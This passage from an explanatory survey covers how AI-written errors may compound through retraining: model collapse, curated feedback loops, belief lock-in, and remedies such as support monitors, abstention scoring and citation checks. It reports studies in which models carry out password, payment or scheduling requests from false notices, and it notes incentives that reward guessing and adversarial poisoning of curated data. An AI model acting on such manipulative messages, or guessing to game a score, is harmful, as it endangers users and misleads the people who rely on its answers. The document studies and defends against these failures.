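It is tempting to put real numbers into the formula. If a were 0.24, the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate to be AI-written or AI-edited, g would have to exceed 4.2, and with a g of 1.2 the error would settle at about 2.1%, hardly above its level in fresh data. (In Yi Liu's experiment, returned articles made up only a sixth of the material.)

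The number of AI-written pages is a poor measure of a. Druck and Smith point out that a person might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them unaided. An AI detector would classify the article as human-written even though the list came from a model, so the count would miss some returned text. The count may also overstate the influence of AI-written pages on search results, since Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the growth in these pages came from poorly connected sites.

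The average also covers subjects that differ widely. For a local bridge closure, with one newspaper report and a dozen rewrites of it, a could be close to 1. The multiplier also varies, even within a single post. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the false story of arson arrests outlasted the false number. Errors could therefore fade on most subjects while growing on a few. None of the audits or experiments described so far has measured g on the open web.

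### Model collapse

Research on repeated training has mostly studied a more general failure than the spread of one error. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a process in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and gradually represents the original data less accurately. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

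The main cause is sampling. Suppose that, on average, one in a thousand pages the current model writes mentions a drug's rare side effect, and the next model learns from a thousand of those pages. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, the next model never learns of the side effect, and no later model can recover it from AI-written text alone. Shumailov and colleagues name two further causes: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

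In the simplest mathematical version, which has only the sampling error, all but one of the possible outputs eventually disappear. Shumailov and colleagues show that each output's chance of surviving equals its share at the start. If 10% of the original pages carry an error and the rest are correct, the error has a 10% chance of taking over and a 90% chance of dying out. Its expected share therefore stays at 10%, even though variety disappears.

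*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that bias makes collapse faster. After 100 equal steps in random directions, a walker is typically about ten steps from the start because the steps partly cancel, while a walker who always goes the same way is 100 steps away. If many models favour a well-formed story over the evidence, their errors may also lean the same way, and small errors could add up over many rounds of training.

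Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse in practice with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. They had the model continue each passage for 64 tokens, then trained the next generation on the output. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the early generations wrote muddled but recognisable sentences about churches. The ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round of training.

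In one respect, severe collapse poses less risk of misinformation than mild damage, because editors and readers would notice it quickly. Text about blue-tailed jackrabbits in an article on church towers, for example, is unlikely to mislead anyone.

### Keeping the old data

In Shumailov's harsher test, each generation's output replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to the old text. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next round of training.

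When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation got worse at predicting the original stories. The error stayed level or fell when the researchers instead added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of data does not fully explain the difference. In another test, the researchers replaced the old data but let the AI-written collection grow to the same size as the accumulated one. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

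They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which are much simpler. If each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds about the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on stays below 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

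This result is good news for the quality of future models, but it is weak evidence about misinformation, because a story about a crab at the beach contains no fact that a model could get wrong. The experiment also did not start from human text, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. If an archive contains an error, such as the minister's extra name, later models will keep training on it. Only fresh data can correct errors about new events, such as the wrong month for next year's bridge closure.

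Accumulation did not prevent all damage either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace some of the disagreement to the term itself. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. In one image experiment, for example, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said that the same result showed collapse being avoided, because for them the error had to keep growing. (Schaeffer worked on both papers, so they are not independent judgements.)

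Two of the eight definitions are relevant to misinformation: the disappearance of rare true material and the appearance of invented material. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can lose information about a drug's rare side effect without starting to make false claims. Schaeffer and colleagues think that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, but that the threat to rare material is real.

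*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that mixing real data into each generation eventually fails if the share of real data gradually shrinks. This is a concern if AI-written text keeps taking up more of the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) looks at networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model has stable sources. The danger comes from models whose information never traces back to a stable source, as with ten websites that all rewrite one another.

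Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, tested a more realistic form of training, in which developers continue to pre-train an existing model. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when much of the data was synthetic. Selecting the synthetic text realistically reduced the damage but did not remove it.

### When facts fail before fluency

For misinformation, the most worrying outcome would be a model that still writes well but gets more facts wrong. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for this outcome in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They repeatedly trained it on Wikipedia text in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages had AI-written continuations. After each round of training, they asked it 100 questions on each of five subjects, including geography and world history.

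In one study, a model trained on AI-written text declined in three stages. At first it kept its knowledge. Then it gave more wrong answers but still followed the question format and wrote fluently. In the last stage, its accuracy approached chance and its text became incoherent. More AI-written text made the decline faster.

One question was about Spain's motives in the Americas, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés. The correct answer was "Expanding territories under Spanish control". With 25% AI-written text, the model still chose it in generation 4. By generation 6 it chose "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of about 94%, and it kept that answer until at least generation 12. With 50%, it had switched by generation 4. With 100%, it was writing fragments about the "Holy Church of the Holy Cross" by generation 6.

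The wrong answer matches a familiar story about European settlers in America. This is consistent with the idea that models fall back on well-known narratives as their knowledge weakens, but a single question with four options can't establish it. The example is also odd because the run with 100% AI-written text starts with the wrong answer, although all three runs should have started from the same untouched model.

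The model's knowledge declined as a side effect of training on its own continuations of other passages, though nobody had put a false claim about Cortés into the training text. Repeated training can therefore produce new errors as well as pass on old ones. In the formula, this would mean that some errors appear even if x0 is zero.

The model lost accuracy much more slowly when its training text matched the subject of the test. Keisha and colleagues repeated the process with passages chosen for their relevance to world religions, then tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points after training on general text. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of about 1 point instead of 13. The experiment used only one small model, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

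*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes similar damage in a language model repeatedly trained on synthetic text. A measure of gender bias in predicting people's occupations generally rose before scores on a standard knowledge test fell significantly. The model also changed people's credentials. In one biography from the fifth round, a woman spent a one-year postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford "where she served as an associate professor of medicine". A developer who watched only the knowledge test scores would have missed both problems.

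A model's confidence may not reveal such errors. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can prevent collapse by using its confidence to filter its own output. But in Keisha's example, a filter that kept answers with confidence above 90% would have kept the wrong answer about Cortés.

### What people choose to keep

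People post the model outputs they like and discard others, so the text that returns to training has already been selected. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of this selection over many generations in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

Their main example is Midjourney, a program that generates four pictures for a request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. A public collection called JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked. A model trained on it learns what people chose, even though the collection contains no ratings and no rejected pictures. In the mathematical version, each possible output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and the chance that they choose it is proportional to e raised to the power r(x). When people choose from a very large number of options,

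new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r over all outputs.

Each round therefore multiplies the odds between two kinds of output by a fixed number. Suppose people keep story-like versions of the news 60% of the time and plain factual versions 40% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour of story-like versions by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If these versions start with a share of 10%, their odds are 1 to 9. After five rounds the odds are about 0.84 to 1, a share of 46%, and after ten rounds the share is 87%. This growth requires only a mild preference for stories among people, and it can happen even if no model favours them.

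The share of story-like versions grows more slowly if people compare only two versions at a time. If they prefer the story-like one in 60% of mixed pairs, Ferbach's formula for small numbers of options gives a share of about 22% after five rounds instead of 46%, because many pairs contain two versions of the same kind and the preference has no effect there.

Fresh data limits the effect. Suppose selection again multiplies the odds by 1.5, but half of each round's text is fresh and 10% of that fresh text is story-like. The story-like share then levels off at about 16%. If only a fifth of the text is fresh, it levels off at 50%. In the linear formula at the start of this section, a × g would be 1.2 in this second case, and the share would grow without limit. It levels off when selection multiplies the odds because story-like versions gain less as fewer plain versions remain to displace.

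Ferbach and colleagues prove that training only on selected AI output pushes the average reward towards its maximum and removes all variation in reward. When they add real data in every round, the average reward still rises above its starting level, but they prove a limit on how far the model can move away from the real data. When users choose from four options, the proof of this limit requires selected output to make up less than a quarter of the training data.

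They tested the theory on small pictures from ten categories. In one run, a classifier stood in for the users and favoured pictures it recognised as aeroplanes. After ten rounds of retraining, the model produced almost only aeroplanes. In a second run, the classifier favoured any picture it could identify with confidence. This rule did not specify a category, but the categories' shares became increasingly unequal because some categories are easier to identify. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the data, the shares stayed roughly equal.

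The experiments did not use text. The 60% to 40% preference for stories is an assumption, and some evidence points against it. Hackenburg's chatbots persuaded people less with storytelling than with apparent facts, and Costello's participants hesitated to post conspiracy claims. Selection strengthens whatever people prefer, including accuracy if they can recognise it. If people kept accurate versions 60% of the time and false ones 40%, the same arithmetic would reduce an error's share from 10% to about 1.4% in five rounds.

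AI models also select text, for example when developers use them to filter training data. In *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024) had six models and fifty people score answers written by humans and machines. The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate human ones. Models other than ChatGPT sometimes gave high scores to answers that ChatGPT had written badly on purpose, although people could easily spot them. These models date from 2023, but the result suggests that automated selection may favour AI-written text whether or not it is accurate.

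Preferences can also change in response to what people see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) find that when models learn only from AI output that users have selected, whatever has an initial advantage eventually dominates, because its popularity makes people like it more. With enough outside data in every round, the system instead reaches the same result from any starting point. A false account that comes out first could therefore benefit from its head start, but only when outside reports are scarce.

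Someone could also manipulate the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers altered some of the preference labels in image experiments like Ferbach's. Adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect of the altered labels.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People in these calculations choose among AI outputs, but their beliefs about the world do not change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds changes in belief. It proposes that AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, and that this cycle leads a whole population to lock in false beliefs.

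Their mathematical model describes a group trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the size of a crowd. In every round, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement and hears an estimate from one AI, which has combined everyone's current opinions. Each person then averages their own estimate with the AI's, weighting each by its confidence. For example, someone who estimates 40,000 with a confidence of 1 and hears 60,000 from the AI with a confidence of 3 arrives at 55,000 with a confidence of 4.

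This method is right for combining independent estimates, but the AI's estimate already contains the person's earlier opinion, so the person counts that opinion twice. When the person then repeats the opinion more confidently, the AI treats it as new evidence and passes it back. Treating the newspaper that copied the minister's Wikipedia entry as a second source is the same mistake.

People usually discount what others tell them. If N is the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's confidence and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's, lock-in occurs when

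(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks on one trip around the loop. The AI takes in the confidence of N − 1 people, each multiplied by λ₁, and every person multiplies the total by λ₂. Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount. The early measurements, with whatever errors they contain, soon outweigh everything that people learn later. Below the threshold, the new measurements eventually outweigh the early ones, and the group finds the true value.

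With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The threshold is this low only if the AI becomes more confident with every extra user. If the AI averaged people's confidence instead, it would give each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the left side would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group gets larger, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

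"False" also has a narrow meaning here. Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will almost certainly not reach the exact true value, and its estimate could still be close. If the first hundred measurements have independent errors, their average may be near the truth, and locking in an estimate of 50,300 for a crowd of 50,000 does little harm. The danger is greater when people share an initial bias, because averaging does not remove it. The proof also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, both of which Qiu and colleagues mention as forces against lock-in.

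A newer simulation supports the idea that double counting drives the drift. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), each of three rounds added one AI-written report and up to three simulated human reports that only repeated it. The more confident the AI was, the more repetitions there were. When models were trained to give less weight to derived reports, the reductions in drift and error averaged 65% to 91%, depending on which of three measures was used.

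### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with written opinions. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an expert authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and combined them into one statement, and each person then updated their opinion according to an assigned level of trust. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have left the US Supreme Court earlier.

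Another model, GPT-4.1, rated each opinion from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg topic, the group started out split between two sides, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9. The groups also ended near one of the two extremes on the other topics, and this result held in eight runs.

The simulation shows that a group of language models can reach agreement through discussion, but the instructions contributed to this result. The researchers told the agents to consult an authority and gave them no new evidence that could have changed the outcome. Copies of a single model also share its tendencies, so they might have drifted to the same position without a feedback loop, much as repeated retelling brought Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts to a similar level of confidence. Repeating the simulation with an authority whose opinion stayed fixed would help to separate these explanations.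 Most of the topics were matters of judgement, so the final opinions on them can't be scored as true or false.

Groups that mix people and AI models may behave differently from groups of AI models alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research in which networks of AI models revising stories lost diversity, while networks that combined people and models kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites evidence that interacting with AI can amplify people's small initial biases. A simulation with only AI agents therefore can't establish what happens in a human population.

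### ChatGPT users before and after an update

The third part of Qiu's study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. The conversations came from 167,062 users over about a year, on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to come from automated applications. They used a language model to extract concepts from the rest, and arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree that puts related ones on nearby branches.

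They then scored the diversity of concepts in users' writing from 0, where the concepts are identical, to 1, where they are all unrelated. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, where lock-in would matter most.

If a loop exists, a new version of a model trained on recent human data should speed up the loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues tested this at three dates when the site switched to a new version, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. They looked for a sudden downward turn in the diversity trend, because most other influences, such as a slow change in who uses the site, should bend it gradually.

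The trend turned downward at all three dates on the main measure, but the results were less consistent on other measures. For the last GPT-3.5 update, the trend on one of these turned slightly upward, although the change was not statistically significant.

The trends over the whole year fit lock-in less well. On the main measure, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both changes were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of specialised work from one model to the other, but they add that this would not explain a large difference in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion.

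They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to guard against results that merely reflected different people joining after an update. They controlled for the date, the language and several other factors. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The p-value on the main measure was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

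Even if a drop after an update is real, a feedback loop may not have caused it. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so users may bring it more of them, or it may give longer answers that keep people on one subject. There are also only three dates, so anything else that happened around them could affect the result. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

To establish a loop, researchers would also need to know that the new versions had learned from conversations with the old ones. They can't tell this from WildChat, because its conversations may never have entered OpenAI's training data. The study assumes that the site's users resemble ChatGPT users in general. A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to a model trained on recent conversations or one trained without them.

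### Less variety without more falsehood

Variety can shrink without any retraining. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories as a group more alike. People who consult the same model will tend to get similar suggestions, and this alone could make users' messages in WildChat more alike over time.

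Some of the change may also be older than chatbots. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, compared English Wikipedia articles from 2013 to 2025 and found that they had been growing steadily more similar before the public began to use large language models. They think earlier AI tools for translation and text editing were probably responsible. Shared templates and stricter editing rules could have the same effect. Researchers who start their comparison at ChatGPT's release might therefore blame it for an existing trend.

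A loss of variety doesn't by itself show whether views have become more or less accurate. When astronomers agreed that the Earth goes round the Sun, their views became less varied and more accurate. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that people who search independently may reach the same answer because the evidence supports it. It recommends looking for a fall in new ideas while important uncertainty remains, which is better evidence of a problem than similarity alone.

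In experiments, diversity can also fall with little change in accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' search simulation, human-written text nearly disappeared from the results, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In Keisha's experiment, accuracy did fall. Qiu's measure of diversity would not distinguish between users who had all accepted a false claim about an election and users who had all accepted its correction.

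According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), researchers have not yet studied the full loop, in which AI makes people's output more alike and that output then trains the same systems. To find out whether errors grow in this loop, they would have to track a set of checkable claims, including obscure ones, through several model releases. For each false claim, they would need to record how many people believed it, how many pages repeated it and how many of those pages contained any fresh reporting.

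## Making models check the evidence behind a story

The multiplier g in the formula for returning errors falls if models repeat fewer claims that their sources don't support. Telling a model to be accurate sometimes helps. In Costello's experiments, it removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's misleading effect. But an instruction may do little when a model has already mistaken a suggested link for an established one, so researchers have also built separate checks and changed how they train models.

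### Checking each post on its own

Hu and colleagues first looked for misleading feeds by measuring how much each post, read alone, changed a model's answer. This didn't work because, in artificial worlds where they knew every fact, feeds that established a claim produced much the same pattern as feeds that only suggested one. A post can sway a model because it is good evidence or because it leads the model to guess.

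Their Grounded Monitor therefore ignores influence and looks for support. Before the main model judges a claim, GPT-4.1-mini gives each post in the feed one of four labels:

- "grounds", if the post alone would establish the claim, assuming the post is accurate
- "abductive", if it makes the claim plausible but needs a further assumption
- "undermines", if it is evidence against the claim
- "irrelevant", if it has no bearing on the claim.

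The monitor then withdraws the abductive posts and checks whether any grounding post remains. It also scores how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (grounding + abductive − undermining posts) / half the number of posts,

with the half rounded up and the score kept between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off if promotion is at least 0.5 and there is no grounding post.

Hu's example is the claim that an airport has closed. Suppose a feed has six posts: two about delayed flights, one about crowded terminals, one about stranded passengers and two about something else. The first four are abductive, and dividing four by three gives 1.33, which the limit reduces to 1. No post establishes the closure, so the alarm goes off. If one of the irrelevant posts quoted an official closure notice, the alarm would not go off.

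After an alarm, the main model still reads the whole feed, but with a fixed warning that no post establishes the claim. It can also answer "uncertain".

The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and for 4.4% of feeds that showed ordinary posts about the same events, arranged in time order. Hu and colleagues then tested four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, all with persuasively arranged feeds. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when they substituted fictional names and regenerated the feeds.

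These gains are less impressive than they look. A model that accepted none of the claims would score 66%, because 158 of the 238 were rumours. With the monitor, all four models did better on the fictional-name version than on the other, and their scores on it ranged from 68.3% to 76.8%. Hu and colleagues never tested the "uncertain" option without the warning, so some of the improvement may come from that option alone.

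The monitor's main weakness is that it needs a single post to establish the claim. Two altitude readings a minute apart can show that a plane descended rapidly, but neither shows it alone, so the monitor would label both as abductive. Even among the true claims, most of which stated a single fact, only 38.8% had a grounding post. Feeds about true claims promoted them as strongly as the rumour feeds promoted rumours, so many true claims presumably set off the alarm too. Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could list the premises a conclusion needs and trace each one to a post, but they haven't built it.

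### Why votes and reviews failed

Hu and colleagues also tried letting models check one another, but majority votes still accepted most of the rumours. A separate reviewing model, which read the feed and the reports of all five runs with their reasons and confidence, accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. The reviewer caught some errors. For example, it rejected the claim that the suspect in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, which four of the five runs had accepted. But it had no new evidence, only five arguments based on the same posts.

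A majority vote also makes whichever answer each run already tends to give even more likely. If five runs each had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, the majority would accept it 84% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors only when each run is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even then, shared errors limit the benefit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as judging whether evidence supports a claim. When the same model voted repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, so a majority of three was hardly better than one vote. Between open models from different companies, the average was about 0.6. In their simplest model, the error of a very large committee approaches

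Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Five fully independent voters with the same accuracy would be wrong only 6% of the time, but with the correlation, no number of voters gets below 14%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement can still be useful in reasoning tasks, but there too the benefit depends on models making different mistakes, which is unlikely if they have all read the same misleading feed.

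### Training against false messages

A model may also correctly judge that a message isn't credible and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices that asked for passwords, payments or schedule changes, each paired with a genuine one. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools for tasks such as payments and calendar changes. The researchers counted how often each model completed the harmful action.

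Models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, so just asking about credibility gave some protection. Ray's questions about the invented Google update had a similar effect.

Some of these failures are understandable, because the model could not verify that a fictional office had really moved a meeting, and the user had explicitly asked for the change. When users instead forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to deal with it, harmful actions fell by 46%, but genuine ones fell by a similar proportion.

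A short advance warning made some models too suspicious. It cut the rate of harmful actions by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests the model carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. The warning made almost no difference to either rate for Qwen3-14B.

Kanaan and colleagues then trained two small models to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests.

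| Model and test | Attacks acted on, before training | Attacks acted on, after | Genuine requests carried out, before | Genuine requests carried out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

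Training on genuine notices alone made both models act on nearly every attack, so the protection came from the false examples. Only Gemma became noticeably too suspicious, and only when it had to rate the message first, when it failed about one genuine request in six. Without the rating, neither model lost genuine requests, but the protection was much weaker. For Llama, it varied so much between training runs that it may not be real. The training and the tests also used the same tools. Nobody has yet shown that such training would stop a model from repeating a false claim in an article.

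### When guessing stops paying

A different remedy is to reward a model for leaving gaps unfilled. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit at all for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

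p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline to answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test without penalties still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

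The scoring works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, an ability researchers call calibration. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether the model abstains when it should. Many models would have failed this test in 2025. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer and raised it from 1 to 100, but they almost never abstained. Guessing rates now differ widely between models, so developers can evidently change this behaviour.

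The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" matters, though. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that too high a reward can teach a model to decline too often. Their small model got about 70% of school maths problems right when it answered. If a right answer earns 1 point, answering earns about 0.7 on average, so a reward much higher than that for declining favours not answering. In runs with such rewards, the model ended up answering a fifth of new problems or fewer, although it could have solved many of the rest.

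A test of isolated facts also can't teach a model to leave gaps in a story where evidence is missing. The test would need questions like the one about Ahmed Merabet, where the right answer is that the information isn't in the posts.

### Rewarding supported answers

Long answers need a different reward, since one answer can contain both well-supported and invented claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But the model also learned to write fewer factual sentences, about 12 per answer on average instead of 16, and its score for covering the important points fell from 0.459 to 0.334.

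The strict reward also halved how often the model's creative writing beat a fixed competitor's, from 20.8% to 10.8%. Sui and colleagues had warned of this kind of loss when they argued that removing hallucinations might remove a useful ability. However, a reward that combined support with coverage and relevance raised supported answers to 27.3%, coverage to 0.499 and creative wins to 29.2%, all above their starting points. The loss therefore came from the all-or-nothing reward, not from training for support itself. But the combined reward produced far fewer supported answers than the strict one, and more than seven in ten answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

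In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) rewarded search models for citing evidence and connecting it, as well as for reaching the right final answer. This worked better than rewarding the final answer alone, and it discouraged shortcuts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead has the model judge the reliability of each reasoning step and build its answer from the reliable ones.

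### Citations that support the sentence

A citation can look sound without supporting the claim it is attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports by 14 models. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. When the models were allowed to search more, with the limit on tool calls rising from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. These support rates may be somewhat too low, because the checking program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

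*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a model-written report that cited a real Chinese court judgment as support for the opposite of the court's reasoning. The judgment's heading called the case a "gift contract dispute", and the model reported that the court had found a gift contract. A reader who only checked that the case existed would have missed the mistake.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three open research systems, in which some models search and take notes and another writes the report. The systems' citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed them. In the best system, notes that combined several documents added a retelling between the sources and the report, and 70.8% of their sampled sentences had mistakes, compared with 3.8% of extracts copied from a single page.

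Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on that system. One gave the writing model the extracts instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the supported share from about 65% to 70% over 50 questions, with no significant change in the quality of the reports. The margin of error was nearly as large as the gain, so the exact improvement is uncertain. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small checking programs can match large models at judging support for a fraction of the cost, so checking every citation afterwards need not be expensive.

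### Who decides what is true?

An objection to all of this is that somebody must decide what counts as true, and a company or government could use that power to suppress claims it dislikes. This applies directly to training with an answer key, because whoever writes the key decides which answers earn a reward.

This objection has less force against checks of whether the evidence supports a claim. A checker can find that seven posts don't establish who died first without knowing who did. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for AI-written research reports, gives one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether the claim is correct given all the evidence. Its instructions also cover the case Hu's monitor can't handle, by letting several sources support a claim together as long as the checker doesn't supply a missing premise.

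People also seem to find it easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites research in which people reliably judged whether a statement was "attributable to an identified source". In Hirsch's study, two people who looked for citation errors had an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Kanaan's study, two people who sorted AI-written news items into true, false, misleading and unverifiable scored only 0.15, because they often disagreed about whether an item was true or unverifiable. The two studies used different tasks and texts, so the comparison is rough.

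A support check does not determine which sources deserve trust. If the local newspaper mistakenly printed that the bridge will close in May, an article that repeated the error and cited the newspaper correctly would pass every check described here.

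## Keeping sources traceable and independent

To catch the wrong month, a search system would need information showing that all the articles giving May derive from one newspaper report, and that the council itself announced June. Several remedies are meant to supply such information or to keep more independent reports available. They apply to the pages and archives that models use, so they could help even if models still favour a neat story.

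### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a text showing that a particular company's model probably chose the words. It would help against the loop mainly on the training route, where developers could check pages for the pattern before training on them.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains how the watermark affects a model's choice of words. A model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about cold weather, and normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see any difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the words fit the key.

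Suppose, as a simplification, that the key gives every candidate word a score between 0 and 1, and the model picks the higher-scoring of two equally likely words. Each word is still chosen half of the time, but the chosen words have an average score of 2/3, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. Over 200 such choices, that gap is about eight times the standard deviation expected from chance, which is enough to identify the text as marked with near certainty. If only 20 of the 200 words involved a real choice, the gap would be less than one standard deviation, which is weak evidence that the text was marked.

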